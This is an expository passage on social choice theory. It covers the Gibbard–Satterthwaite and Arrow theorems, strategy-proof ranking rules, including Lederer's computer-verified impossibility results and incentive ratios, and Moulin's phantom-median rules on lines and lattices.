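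Gibbard went in the opposite direction. He used Arrow's theorem to prove the result for game forms, from which he derived the result for rankings.

Neither theorem applies to procedures that involve chance, as Endriss (2023) notes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, and some of these procedures give every voter a reason to be honest.

### Guarding only against small lies

A designer might settle for less than full strategy-proofness. If voters would only lie by swapping two neighbouring outcomes on their ballots, a rule needs to prevent only those lies. Panda and colleagues call such a rule locally strategy-proof and argue that this is the right standard where people can't depart far from their true preferences.

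When every ranking is possible, the weaker standard makes no difference. Suppose a voter swaps two adjacent alternatives and the winner changes from x to y. If the voter can't gain by making or undoing the swap, the old ballot must rank x above y and the new one y above x. The swap changes the order of only one pair, so that pair must be x and y, and the voter must have raised y past x. So swapping two losers never changes the winner, and neither does raising the winner by one place. As noted earlier, these two properties together amount to strong monotonicity, so Reny's proof applies.

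On smaller sets of rankings, a rule can be locally strategy-proof without being strategy-proof. In the circle example, no two of the eight rankings differ by a single exchange, so every rule is locally strategy-proof, including many that are fair to all voters.

Panda and colleagues show that local strategy-proofness and unanimity can force a dictator only if the set of rankings meets a two-part condition. First, a series of single exchanges must connect any two rankings in the set. Second, from any ranking, at least two different outcomes must be able to become the new favourite through exchanges that keep the old favourite on top until the last one. Single-peaked preferences fail the second part because, if a voter's peak is at the end of the line, only the outcome next to it can replace it. Panda and colleagues also prove that full strategy-proofness and unanimity force a dictator on every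 set of rankings that meets the condition, provided that each outcome is first in at least one ranking.

### Leaving out unanimous preferences

Reny's proof starts with a profile at which everyone ranks a first, and it rules out b at profile 6 because everyone there prefers c to b. Such unanimity is unlikely in a large electorate with few candidates. Before voting, a committee might also strike out every option that all members rank below some other option, so that no unanimous comparison remains. This raises the question of whether the theorem depends on profiles that hardly ever occur.

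Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, consider only the profiles at which no outcome is Pareto-dominated, meaning that for any two outcomes x and y, at least one voter prefers x to y and at least one prefers y to x. They prove that with three or more voters, a rule that is strategy-proof on these profiles and has at least three possible winners is still dictatorial.

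This was harder to prove than the original theorem. All the earlier proofs Campbell and Kelly know of use profiles with dominated outcomes. The usual method of changing ballots one at a time can also fail, because whether a voter may switch to a new ballot now depends on the other ballots. Campbell and Kelly therefore have to connect profiles through sequences of profiles in which voters still disagree about every pair of outcomes. They first prove the result for three voters and three outcomes, then extend it to more voters and finally to more outcomes.

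The result needs at least three voters. If there are only two and they disagree about every pair, their rankings are opposites. Neither voter can then change their ballot alone without agreeing with the other about some pair, so neither can lie within the permitted profiles, and every rule is strategy-proof.

Putting some of the excluded profiles back can make a non-dictatorial, strategy-proof rule possible. In an example with three outcomes and an odd number of voters, Campbell and Kelly add to the permitted profiles all those at which every voter ranks z first. Their rule chooses z at the added profiles and the majority winner between x and y at all others. If x wins, at least one voter prefers x to z, because the profile has no dominated outcomes. A voter who prefers z to x therefore can't, by lying, produce a profile at which everyone ranks z first. The same is true if y wins, and no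 one can gain by lying in the majority vote between x and y. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, all three outcomes can win, and there is no dictator.

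## Arrow's theorem and rules that return a ranking

Gibbard derived his theorem from an older one about a different kind of rule. A hiring committee often wants a ranking of all the applicants rather than a single name, in case the first choice turns the job down. A ranking rule, which economists call a social welfare function, takes a profile of rankings and returns a collective ranking of all the outcomes. We assume that neither the ballots nor the result contain ties. For ranking rules, the conditions we need are as follows:

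- A rule is Pareto efficient if the result ranks x above y whenever all voters do.
- A rule satisfies independence if the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- A rule is dictatorial if the result always equals the ballot of one fixed voter.

**Arrow's theorem.** If there are at least three outcomes and voters may have any ranking, every ranking rule that is Pareto efficient and satisfies independence is dictatorial.

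Arrow also allowed ties. The dictator then settles only the pairs on which they are not indifferent.

Ordering each pair of alternatives by majority vote satisfies independence and Pareto efficiency, but does not always produce a ranking. The results can form a cycle, as they do with the earlier ballots abc, bca and cab. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* separately requires the result to be an ordering, "never a cycle".

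Borda's method always gives a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose three voters submit abc and two submit bca. With two points for a first place and one for a second, b has seven points and a has six. If the last two voters change to bac, a has eight points and b still has seven. The collective order of a and b has reversed, although no voter has changed how they rank a and b.

Independence compares two profiles over the same outcomes. People often explain it with a candidate who dies or withdraws, but a withdrawal keeps the ballots and removes an outcome. If c withdraws from the first of these profiles and the group counts again, a beats b by three points to two, which is a different failure from a violation of independence. Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, trace the confusion to Arrow, whose examples concerned withdrawal although his formal definition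 did not.

### Why there must be a dictator

In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow checks two of Geanakoplos's proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The shorter proof, slightly simplified here, has two steps.

**Step 1. The same split between voters gives the same result for every pair.** Suppose the result ranks a above b, and we put a third outcome c directly below b on every ballot. The result still ranks a above b by independence, and it ranks b above c by Pareto efficiency, so it ranks a above c. Each voter now orders a and c the same way as a and b. By independence, a beats c whenever the voters split over a and c as they did over a and b. If the result ranks b above a, we put c directly above b instead, and c beats a.

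The same argument lets us replace a. By replacing one outcome at a time, we can get from any pair to any other, including its reverse. For example, we can go from (a, b) to (a, c), then to (b, c), and then to (b, a). So if a group of voters can carry one pair against everyone else, it can carry every pair.

**Step 2: one voter decides every pair.** Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora all rank b above a, then switch to a above b one at a time, in that order. One of these switches must flip the result. Suppose it is Ben's. Just before he switches, Ben and Cora get their way against Ada, and just after, Ada and Ben get their way against Cora. By step 1, both majorities get their way on every pair.

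In any profile where Ben ranks x above y, we can move a third outcome z to the top of Ada's ballot, to the bottom of Cora's, and between x and y on Ben's. Ben and Cora then rank x above z, so the result does too. Ada and Ben rank z above y, so the result does too. The result therefore ranks x above y. Moving z did not change how anybody orders x and y, so by independence the result already ranked x above y before the move. The result therefore agrees with Ben on every pair. With more voters, the same argument works if we treat those who switch before Ben like Ada and those who switch after him like Cora.

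Step 1 is easy to get wrong when the two pairs overlap. Nipkow found missing cases of this kind in two versions of Geanakoplos's proof and in a textbook chapter by Noam Nisan.

### The monotonicity condition that Arrow dropped

Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, started from the two main ways in which a capitalist democracy makes social choices, voting and the market. The book that followed in 1951 did not assume Pareto efficiency. In its place it had two other conditions:

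- **Positive association.** If the result ranks x above y, and some voters raise x while keeping the other outcomes in the same order, the result still ranks x above y.
- **Non-imposition.** For any two outcomes x and y, the result ranks x above y at some profile.

Positive association is simple monotonicity adapted to ranking rules. Despite the similar names, it is much weaker than strong positive association, another name for strong monotonicity.

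Non-imposition, positive association and independence together imply Pareto efficiency. Suppose every voter ranks x above y at profile P. By non-imposition, the result ranks x above y at some profile Q. If x is raised to the top of every ballot in Q, x stays above y in the result by positive association. Every voter now ranks x above y, just as at P, so by independence the result ranks x above y at P.

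In the 1963 second edition, Arrow replaced both conditions with Pareto efficiency. The encyclopedia article *Arrow's impossibility theorem* notes that the proof had used the monotonicity condition only to derive Pareto efficiency. The table compares five rules under both versions of the theorem, for three or more outcomes and an odd number of voters.

| Rule | Always a ranking | Independence | Positive association | Non-imposition | Pareto efficient |
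|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Borda, alphabetical tie-break | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Always alphabetical order | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cora's ballot reversed | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cora's ballot | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The fourth rule shows why the 1951 version of the theorem needed positive association. Cora's ballot alone determines the group ranking, but she is not a dictator in Arrow's sense because the group ranking is always the reverse of hers.

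The newer version is stronger because it assumes less. With two outcomes, a rule can be Pareto efficient without being monotone, as the odd-number rule described earlier is with three voters. With three or more outcomes, Arrow's theorem shows that every efficient rule satisfying independence is a dictatorship, and dictatorships are monotone. A designer who insists on efficiency and independence therefore gains no additional rules by giving up monotonicity.

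### From a strategy-proof rule to a collective ranking

Gibbard connected Arrow's theorem to strategy-proofness by turning a social choice function into a ranking rule. If a social choice function f is onto and strategy-proof, it is strongly monotone and Pareto efficient, as shown earlier. To compare a and b at a profile, we move both to the top of every ballot, keeping their relative order and the order of the other alternatives. For instance, the ballot cbad becomes bacd. We then apply f and rank a above b if a wins.

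The following steps, based on Nipkow's version, show that this procedure meets Arrow's conditions.

1. **Every pair gets a verdict.** After the lift, every voter ranks a and b above everything else, so by Pareto efficiency one of the two wins.
2. **The verdicts never form a cycle.** Suppose a beats b, and b beats c. Lift all three outcomes. If b won, it would also win when we lift only a and b, because nothing would overtake it. But a wins there. If c won, it would likewise win when we lift only b and c, but b wins there. So a wins, and it still wins when we lift only a and c.
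3. **The ranking is Pareto efficient.** If every voter ranks a above b, the lift puts a at the top of every ballot, so a wins.
4. **Independence holds.** Take two profiles at which each voter orders a and b the same way. After the lift, they differ only in the order of the outcomes below a and b. Nothing overtakes the winner, so it is the same at both.

By Arrow's theorem, the ranking rule has a dictator, say Ben. Suppose f chooses x at some profile, and let y be any other outcome. If we lift x and y, nothing overtakes x, so f still chooses x and the collective ranking puts x above y. Ben's ranking is the collective ranking, so Ben prefers x to y. Since y could be any other outcome, f always chooses Ben's favourite.

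The construction may not produce a ranking if f is not strategy-proof. For example, suppose f is plurality and the ballots are abc, bca and cab. If we lift a and b to the top of every ballot, a has two first places and wins. Similarly, b wins if we lift b and c, and c wins if we lift a and c. These results form a cycle, not a ranking, so Arrow's theorem does not apply.

Many authors call Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem equivalent, meaning that each is easy to derive from the other. Nipkow doubts this, because the computer-checked derivation of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's was only 20% shorter than a direct proof of Arrow's theorem.

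### Preference reversal

Eliaz links the two theorems in another way, by treating them as cases of a single result based on a condition called preference reversal. For a ranking rule, the condition requires that whenever the collective ranking switches from x above y to y above x, at least one voter has made the same switch. For a social choice function, it requires that whenever the winner changes from x to y, at least one voter has gone from preferring x to preferring y.

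**Strong monotonicity implies preference reversal.** Suppose a strongly monotone social choice function chooses x at profile P and y at profile Q, but no voter has switched from x above y to y above x. Let R be Q with x and y lifted to the top of every ballot.

- Between Q and R nothing overtakes y. Only x can be above y in R, and the lift did not change the order of the two. So y wins at R.
- Between P and R nothing overtakes x. Only y can be above x in R, and a voter who ranks y above x in R also did so in Q. Since nobody switched from x to y, that voter did so in P too. So x wins at R.

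This is a contradiction, because the function returns only one outcome at R. The converse also holds. Suppose the winner changed from x to y although nothing had overtaken x in any voter's ranking. Then no voter switched from preferring x to preferring y, which violates preference reversal. The two conditions are therefore equivalent for social choice functions.

**Independence and Pareto efficiency imply preference reversal.** Suppose a ranking rule satisfies both conditions and there are at least three outcomes. Suppose also that the result ranks a above b at profile P and b above a at profile Q, but no voter switched from a above b to b above a. By independence, somebody must have changed their order of a and b, so some voters switched from b above a to a above b. By Pareto efficiency, somebody ranked a above b at P, and somebody ranked b above a at Q. Neither of these voters can have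 switched, so the voters fall into the groups in the table. Eliaz then adds a third outcome, c, to both profiles without changing how anybody orders a and b.

| Voters | Order at P | Order at Q | P with c added | Q with c added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a | b above a | a above b | bca | abc |
| Always preferred a | a above b | a above b | cab | acb |
| Always preferred b | b above a | b above a | bca | bac |
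| Result | a above b | b above a | c above a above b | b above a above c |

In the fourth column everybody ranks c above a, and in the last column everybody ranks a above c, so Pareto efficiency gives the results shown. The result therefore ranks c above b in one column and b above c in the other. This contradicts independence, because each group orders b and c the same way in both columns.

Eliaz then adapts Reny's proof to show that any rule satisfying Pareto efficiency and preference reversal is dictatorial. The result implies both theorems and covers some other rules, such as those that return a winner and a runner-up. It also explains why Arrow could drop positive association, since independence and efficiency already imply a monotonicity condition.

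Man and Takayama prove the same theorems without using monotonicity. They require that a unanimously preferred outcome win, that choices from a set depend only on preferences over that set, and that removing losers not change the winner. These conditions force a dictator when voters may have any preferences, but they do not even guarantee monotonicity when the possible profiles are limited. In an example with only two possible profiles, one voter moves x above y and the winner changes from x to y, yet all the conditions hold.

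### What a voter wants from a ranking

A rule that returns a whole ranking produces more than a single winner, so it might leave more room for strategy-proofness. To find out, we have to decide which rankings a voter would prefer as the result. For example, if Ada's true ranking is abc, it isn't obvious whether she would prefer bac or cab.

A common answer uses the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The ranking bac differs from Ada's on one pair and cab on two, so she prefers bac. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) calls a ranking rule strategy-proof if no voter can reduce the Kemeny distance between the result and their true ranking by submitting a false one.

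The natural rule to try is the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Lederer credits Athanasoglou and colleagues with showing that it is strategy-proof for up to three outcomes with a suitable tie-break. It is not strategy-proof for four outcomes, as the next example shows. The example is Lederer's, with the letters changed so that ties go to the alphabetically first ranking. Five voters submit ballots, and the fifth voter's true ranking is badc.

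| Ballot | Distance to dcba | Distance to adcb |
|---|---|---|
| cbad | 3 | 4 |
| adcb | 3 | 0 |
| dbca | 1 | 4 |
| cdab | 2 | 3 |
| Last voter, honest: badc | 4 | 3 |
| Last voter, false: abdc | 5 | 2 |
| Total with the honest ballot | 13 | 14 |
| Total with the false ballot | 14 | 13 |

If everyone is honest, the rule returns dcba, which differs from the last voter's true ranking on four pairs. With the false ballot, adcb ties with two other rankings for the smallest total and wins the tie-break. It differs from the voter's true ranking on only three pairs.

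With this lie, the voter gains two pairs, a above d and a above c, but loses b above a. Bossert and Sprumont proposed a weaker condition, betweenness strategy-proofness, that allows such trade-offs. A ranking is between a voter's true ranking and the honest result if it agrees with the voter on every pair where the honest result does. The condition requires only that no lie produce such a ranking that differs from the honest result, because the voter would then gain without losing anything.

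The Kemeny rule satisfies this condition for any number of outcomes. Suppose that o is the result when a voter votes honestly, that r lies between o and the voter's true ranking, and that r and o differ on k pairs. The voter agrees with r on all k pairs, so the honest ballot is k closer to r than to o. No ballot can be more than k closer, so if o wins when the voter is honest, no false ballot can make r win instead. A monotone rule for two outcomes is strategy-proof for the same reason.

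### An impossibility theorem for ranking rules

Lederer proves that no Pareto efficient ranking rule that treats all voters equally satisfies the stronger strategy-proofness condition, which is based on Kemeny distance, in the cases marked "no" below.

| Outcomes | Voters | Is there such a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | any number | yes, the Kemeny rule |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | yes |
| 4 | a multiple of 4 | no |
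| 5 or more | any even number | no |
| 5 or more | an odd number, at least 3 | no, if the result must also rank x above y whenever all but one voter do |

The theorem leaves some cases open, such as four outcomes and six voters. The extra condition in the last row is easy to accept in a large electorate but not in a committee of three, where it lets any two members overrule the third.

A second theorem concerns rules that return the majority order whenever majority votes on each pair produce a ranking. Lederer proves by hand that, with at least four outcomes, none of these rules is strategy-proof for any odd number of voters from nine up or any even number from 18 up. With exactly four outcomes, a computer proof extends this to every number of voters from three up. A group of three or five people ranking four outcomes can therefore have a strategy-proof rule that treats members equally, but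 only if the rule sometimes overrides a consistent majority order.

Both theorems are less severe than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in that they allow a ranking rule to be strategy-proof and Pareto efficient without being dictatorial. Athanasoglou and colleagues constructed such rules, but the rules do not treat voters equally. That would be hard to accept in a public election, though it might be acceptable on a panel with a chair.

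The main theorem relies on a computer search. With five outcomes and two voters, there are 120 possible rankings and 14,400 profiles. Lederer wrote a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each statement of the form "the rule returns this ranking at this profile". Its clauses require exactly one result per profile and forbid any pair of results that would let a voter gain by lying. Lederer left out results that would violate Pareto efficiency and merged profiles that differ only in who cast which ballot. The formula has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true, showed in less than a minute that no such values exist. It did the same for four outcomes and four voters.

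Two short arguments extend the solver's impossibility results to the other cases. If a suitable rule existed for more outcomes, we could get one for fewer by adding the extra outcomes in a fixed order at the bottom of every ballot, applying the rule, and deleting them from the result. If a suitable rule existed for a multiple of the number of voters, we could get one for the original number by copying each ballot the required number of times and applying the rule. Either way, we would have a rule that the solver has shown to be impossible.

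A written proof for five outcomes and two voters is more than 20 pages long and applies strategy-proofness over 3,000 times, so hardly anyone will check it by hand. Lederer's former co-author Manuel Eberl therefore verified the whole theorem in Isabelle, including both computer searches and the two extensions. A reader who trusts Isabelle only needs to check that the definitions are right.

### How much a voter can gain

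Voters might gain little by lying even under a rule that can be manipulated. Lederer measures this gain by the incentive ratio. For a given voter and lie, take the number of pairs of alternatives on which the resulting ranking agrees with the voter's true ranking when they lie, divided by the same number when they are honest. The incentive ratio is the largest value of this quotient over all profiles, with any number of voters. It equals 1 exactly when the rule is strategy-proof.

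| Rule | Incentive ratio with m outcomes, m ≥ 4 | With ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, plurality and other scoring rules | unlimited | unlimited |
| Kemeny rule | between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | 35 to 45 |
| Smallest total of squared Kemeny distances | m(m − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Minimal Compromise rule | m − 2 | 8 |

Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. Under the Kemeny rule, a voter whose true ranking agrees with the result of honest voting on only one pair can sometimes get a result that agrees on 35 by misreporting that ranking.

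An unlimited ratio can reflect a small gain, because the ratio is infinite whenever a voter who agrees with the result on no pair can gain even one. Under plurality, a lie can gain at most m − 2 pairs, but under Borda's method a voter can go from no pairs to roughly m²/4. All these figures are worst cases and do not measure how often a voter would get such a chance.

The Minimal Compromise rule orders outcomes by the worst place that any voter gives them. Its incentive ratio is the lowest possible for a Pareto efficient rule that scores each outcome by how often it appears in each place. The rule can work poorly in large groups because a single last place gives an outcome the lowest score. If every outcome is ranked last by at least one voter, the tie-break determines the whole ranking. The rule is better suited to a few voters ranking many outcomes, where its incentive ratio is also lower.

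These results depend on the assumption that every pair matters equally to a voter. If voters care only about which outcome comes first, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies instead. Lederer leaves open whether some weighting between these two cases would allow an attractive strategy-proof rule. A hiring committee should therefore ask what it will use the ranking for. If it has one post to fill and expects its first choice to accept, its members have the same reasons to lie as voters choosing a single winner.

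## Building strategy-proof rules when outcomes are ordered

When voters agree on the order of outcomes along a line, many strategy-proof rules treat everyone equally. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora must choose a number from 0 to 10. Their preferences are single-peaked, with true peaks (favourite numbers) at 2, 4 and 9, and each submits a peak as a ballot.

The mean is 5. If Cora reports 10 instead of 9, the mean rises to 5.33, which she prefers. The median is 4, and no false report helps anybody. Ben already has his favourite. Cora can change the median only by reporting a number below 4, which lowers it, and Ada can change it only by reporting a number above 4, which raises it.

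Both rules are order-preserving, so that property cannot explain the difference. Pareto efficiency cannot explain it either, because the mean of the peaks is efficient but open to manipulation, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) note in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*.

### The betweenness condition

With everyone else's ballots fixed, let p be one voter's peak, r the result when she reports it, and s the result of some false report.

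**Betweenness condition.** For every voter, every profile and every false report, r lies between p and s, or equals one of them.

The mean violates this condition. Cora's peak p is 9, the truthful result r is 5, and her lie moves the result to s = 5.33, which is closer to her peak. Under the median, the truthful result is 4 and her lies can only produce results of 4 or less, so the truthful result is always between those results and her peak.

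*The condition implies strategy-proofness.* Since r lies between p and s, or equals one of them, a voter with single-peaked preferences likes r at least as much as s.

*Strategy-proofness implies the condition if the rule uses only the peaks.* Suppose r is not between p and s. If s lies between p and r, the voter prefers s to r and gains by lying. Otherwise, p lies between r and s. Single-peakedness allows either ranking of two numbers on opposite sides of the peak, so some voter with peak p prefers s to r and gains by lying.

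The condition also limits how a ballot can affect the result. If a voter's peak is above the result, no report at or above the result changes it, and a report below the result can only lower it or leave it the same. The reverse is true for a voter whose peak is below the result. Every rule that satisfies the betweenness condition is therefore order-preserving.

The second half of the proof assumes that voters may weigh the two sides of their peak differently. If everyone judges a number only by its distance from their peak, more rules are strategy-proof. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that the results of these rules can jump. For example, let the result be 2 if Cora's peak is 5 or less, and 8 otherwise. She always gets the nearer of the two numbers, so she has no reason to lie. But if her peak is 4.9 and she minds numbers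 below it more than numbers above it, she would rather report 6 and get 8.

### Moulin's theorem

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the strategy-proof rules that use only the peaks and treat voters equally.

**Theorem.** With n voters who may have any single-peaked preferences, a rule that uses only their peaks is anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if there are n + 1 fixed numbers such that the result is always the median of these numbers and the n peaks.

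The fixed numbers work like ballots from extra voters whose votes never change, so Border and Jordan later called them phantoms. Any such median satisfies the betweenness condition for the same reason the ordinary median does.

For the other direction, take an anonymous, strategy-proof rule on the scale from 0 to 10. Let bₖ be the result when k voters report 10 and the others report 0. These n + 1 results are the phantoms. If a profile has result r, voters who report more than r can move to 10, and voters who report less than r can move to 0, without changing the result.

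- If no voter is exactly at r, the result is therefore bₖ, where k is the number of voters above r. Then n − k peaks and k other phantoms are at or below r, while k peaks and n − k other phantoms are at or above it. With n numbers on each side, r is the median.
- If some voters are at r, moving all of them to 0 cannot raise the result, and moving all of them to 10 cannot lower it. So bⱼ ≤ r ≤ bₖ, where j voters are above r and k are at or above it. Counting as before shows that r is again the median.

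If the rule is also Pareto efficient, it must return 0 when everyone reports 0 and 10 when everyone reports 10. Two of the phantoms are then 0 and 10, which cancel out and leave n − 1 phantoms for the designer to choose. The table shows four choices for three voters with peaks 2, 4 and 9.

| Phantoms | All five numbers in order | Result | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 2, 4, 9 | 2 | lowest peak (quota 3) |
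| 0 and 10 | 0, 2, 4, 9, 10 | 4 | median peak (quota 2) |
| 10 and 10 | 2, 4, 9, 10, 10 | 9 | highest peak (quota 1) |
| 5 and 5 | 2, 4, 5, 5, 9 | 5 | 5, unless all want more or all want less |

The first three rules are the quota rules introduced earlier. For n voters and quota q, the designer places n − q phantoms at the top of the scale and q − 1 at the bottom. The last rule keeps the outcome at a status quo of 5 unless all voters want to move away from it in the same direction.

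Evenly spaced phantoms, here 3⅓ and 6⅔, make the rule behave like the mean when opinions are extreme. If one voter wants 10 and two want 0, the result is 3⅓, whereas the ordinary median is 0. A group dividing a budget between two purposes may prefer this, since a large minority still gets a share.

Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, explains that a strategy-proof rule satisfies the assumption of using only the peaks exactly when its possible results form an interval, with no gaps. The earlier rule that let Cora choose between fees of 20 and 40 has a gap between those two results, so it must use more than her peak.

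Weymark also gives a full proof of Moulin's result for rules that may treat voters unequally. Such a rule has one fixed number for each set of voters, or 2ⁿ numbers for n voters. For each set, we take the largest of its fixed number and its members' peaks, and the rule selects the smallest of these values. Under all these rules, the other voters' ballots determine the interval of outcomes a voter can obtain, and she gets the one closest to her peak. When Ada and Ben report 2 and 4 under the ordinary median, Cora's interval runs from 2 to 4, so she gets 4 if her peak is 4 or higher.

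Phantoms inside the scale can make a rule manipulable when voters have other kinds of preferences. Preferences are single-crossing if we can line up the voters so that, for any two outcomes, everyone who prefers the lower one stands before everyone who prefers the higher one. According to *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti, 2006), the anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rules for such preferences are those with each phantom at one end of the scale or the other. Only the first three rules in the table qualify.

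### Why groups cannot gain on a line

Groups of voters cannot manipulate Moulin's rules either. If every member of a group would gain from raising the result above r, their peaks must all be above r. If they change their ballots one at a time, the first change leaves the result at r or lowers it. The next voter's peak is still above the result, so each later change also leaves the result where it is or lowers it, and it never rises above r. The same argument rules out a joint gain from lowering the result.

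### Meets, joins and iterated medians

Many decisions have several parts, and their outcomes are only partially ordered. A lattice is a partially ordered set in which any two outcomes x and y have a meet and a join. The meet, x ∧ y, is the highest outcome at or below both, and the join, x ∨ y, is the lowest outcome at or above both. For two numbers, the meet is the smaller and the join is the larger, while for two sets of candidates ordered by inclusion, they are the intersection and the union.

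An outcome z lies between x and y if

x ∧ y ≤ z ≤ x ∨ y.

If an outcome consists of a fee and a closing time, the outcomes between x and y fill the rectangle that has x and y at opposite corners. The median of three outcomes is

m(x, y, z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (y ∧ z) ∨ (x ∧ z).

Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness in Bounded Distributive Lattices*, extend Moulin's theorem to lattices that are bounded and distributive. A lattice is bounded if it has a lowest outcome, 0, and a highest outcome, 1, and distributive if x ∧ (y ∨ z) always equals (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z). The paper's examples include choosing a set of people, grading several candidates, and setting a poverty threshold that combines several kinds of deprivation.

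The betweenness condition is sufficient for strategy-proofness if each voter has a single favourite and an outcome between two others is never worse than both. If the honest result r is between the voter's favourite p and the result s of a false report, then r is not worse than both p and s. Either r is the favourite, or it is worse than p and so must be at least as good as s.

**Theorem.** On a bounded distributive lattice, a rule that takes each voter's favourite outcome as a ballot is strategy-proof if and only if it satisfies the betweenness condition, or equivalently, if and only if it is an iterated median of ballots and fixed outcomes.

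An iterated median is a median whose inputs may themselves be medians. To construct one from a rule f, start with the first voter's ballot. With the other ballots fixed, the result is

f(x₁, x₂, …) = m(f(0, x₂, …), x₁, f(1, x₂, …)).

The same step then removes the second voter's ballot from the two outer terms, and so on until only fixed outcomes remain there. With two voters, these are f(0, 0), f(0, 1), f(1, 0) and f(1, 1). If the rule returns 0 when both report 0, 1 when both report 1, and c when one reports 0 and the other reports 1, the formula simplifies to m(x₁, x₂, c), where the fixed outcome c is a phantom, as on a line.

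The theorem also holds under a different version of single-peakedness, in which any outcome y is strictly worse than every other outcome between y and the voter's favourite. On lattices that are not lines, the two versions can allow quite different preferences.

### A rule that only groups can manipulate

Savaglio and Vannucci illustrate the theorem with a committee of five that must decide whether a senior post should require strict qualifications and whether it should require high seniority. The four outcomes form a square, with "neither" at the bottom, "both" at the top and the two single requirements in between. The committee decides each requirement by majority vote, a rule that is an iterated median and therefore strategy-proof.

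| Members | Favourite | Second choice | Tied for last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | qualifications only | both | neither, seniority only |
| 3 and 4 | seniority only | both | neither, qualifications only |
| 5 | neither | qualifications only | seniority only, both |

If everyone votes honestly, each requirement gets two of the five votes, so neither passes. If the first four members instead all vote for both requirements, both pass, and all four prefer that result.

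Just two members can gain by trading votes. If members 1 and 3 vote for both requirements and the others vote honestly, each requirement gets three votes and both pass. Members 1 and 3 then each get their second choice instead of their last. Neither could have gained alone. If only member 1 votes for both, only seniority passes, and member 1 likes that no better than having neither requirement pass.

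Such a trade is hard to enforce in a secret ballot. If member 1 keeps the bargain and member 3 votes honestly, the outcome is seniority only, which is member 3's first choice. Any joint lie under a strategy-proof rule has this weakness, because each member does at least as well by voting honestly, whatever the others do. Collusion is a greater danger when members vote openly or deal with one another repeatedly.

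Savaglio and Vannucci prove that every bounded distributive lattice that is not a line contains a smaller lattice on which some rule is safe from manipulation by individuals but not by groups. Choosing a different rule seldom avoids this problem. Suppose a lattice has two outcomes directly above the lowest one, as the committee's does. Those two, their join and the lowest outcome form a square. No anonymous rule is safe from manipulation by groups if it treats the two middle outcomes alike and can produce all four of the square's outcomes from ballots within the square.

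Barberà and colleagues give a general condition under which strategy-proofness also rules out manipulation by groups. The condition applies, at every profile and for any outcomes y and z, to the voters who prefer y to z. For any two of these voters, i and j, either j must rank below y everything that i ranks no higher than z, or i must rank below y everything that j ranks no higher than z. These comparisons between voters must also not form a cycle. Single-peaked preferences on a line satisfy the condition. It fails in the committee because members 1 and 3 both prefer "both" to "neither", but each ranks the other's favourite no higher than "neither".

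With three yes-or-no decisions, the result can be worse for every voter than some other outcome. Barberà and colleagues consider three voters electing members to a club, where a candidate needs two votes. Each voter likes a different pair of candidates and dislikes the third enough to prefer an empty club to one with all three. Every candidate gets two votes, so all three join, although every voter would rather have elected nobody.

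### Rankings with ties

In some sets of outcomes, every pair has a join but some pairs have no meet. Rankings that allow ties are an example, if we order them so that merging neighbouring places into a tie moves a ranking up. The join of abc and acb puts a first and ties b with c. The two have no meet, because merging can't turn any single ranking into both.

A join-semilattice is a partially ordered set in which any two outcomes have a join. Savaglio and Vannucci (2022), in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation*, study finite join-semilattices in which any three outcomes x, y and z have a median, (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ z). They characterize all the strategy-proof rules for voters who like every outcome between their favourite and a second outcome at least as much as the second.

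One of these is the co-majority rule. When applied to rankings, it places a set of outcomes above all the rest if a majority of ballots does so. Outcomes that no such set separates are tied. Any two majorities share a voter, so one of any two accepted sets contains the other, and together the sets form a single ranking. The ballots abc, bca and cab, which produce a majority cycle, give a three-way tie.

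This rule treats voters equally and is strategy-proof, and if everyone submits the same ranking, it returns that ranking. It is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it violates independence. For the ballots abc, acb and bca, the result ranks a first, with b and c tied below it. If the third voter changes to abc, the result becomes abc, although nobody has changed how they order b and c.

The rule also produces many ties, some of them hard to defend. On the ballots abcd, cabd and dabc, every voter ranks a above b, but the rule ties a, b and c and puts d last. Lederer's impossibility theorem for ranking rules does not apply because it assumes a result without ties. A hiring committee that needs a definite order would have to break the ties, and breaking them could give members a reason to lie.

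### When preferences are not single-peaked

If single-peakedness fails, even the simplest of Moulin's rules can become manipulable. Suppose Cora's ideal fee is 40, but she would rather pay nothing than 20, because 20 would buy only half a repair. Ada and Ben both report 20. Under the rule that picks the lowest peak, Cora can change the result from 20 to 0 by reporting 0. She can do the same under the median rule if Ada reports 0 and Ben reports 20.

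*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) turns this observation into an exact test of whether preferences are single-peaked. The outcomes lie on a tree, a network in which exactly one path connects any two outcomes. An extreme rule is defined for each end of the tree. It finds the smallest connected part that contains all the voters' favourites and picks the outcome in it closest to that end. On a line, the two extreme rules pick the lowest and the highest peak. If every outcome is some possible voter's favourite, all the extreme rules are strategy-proof exactly when all possible preferences are single-peaked on that tree.

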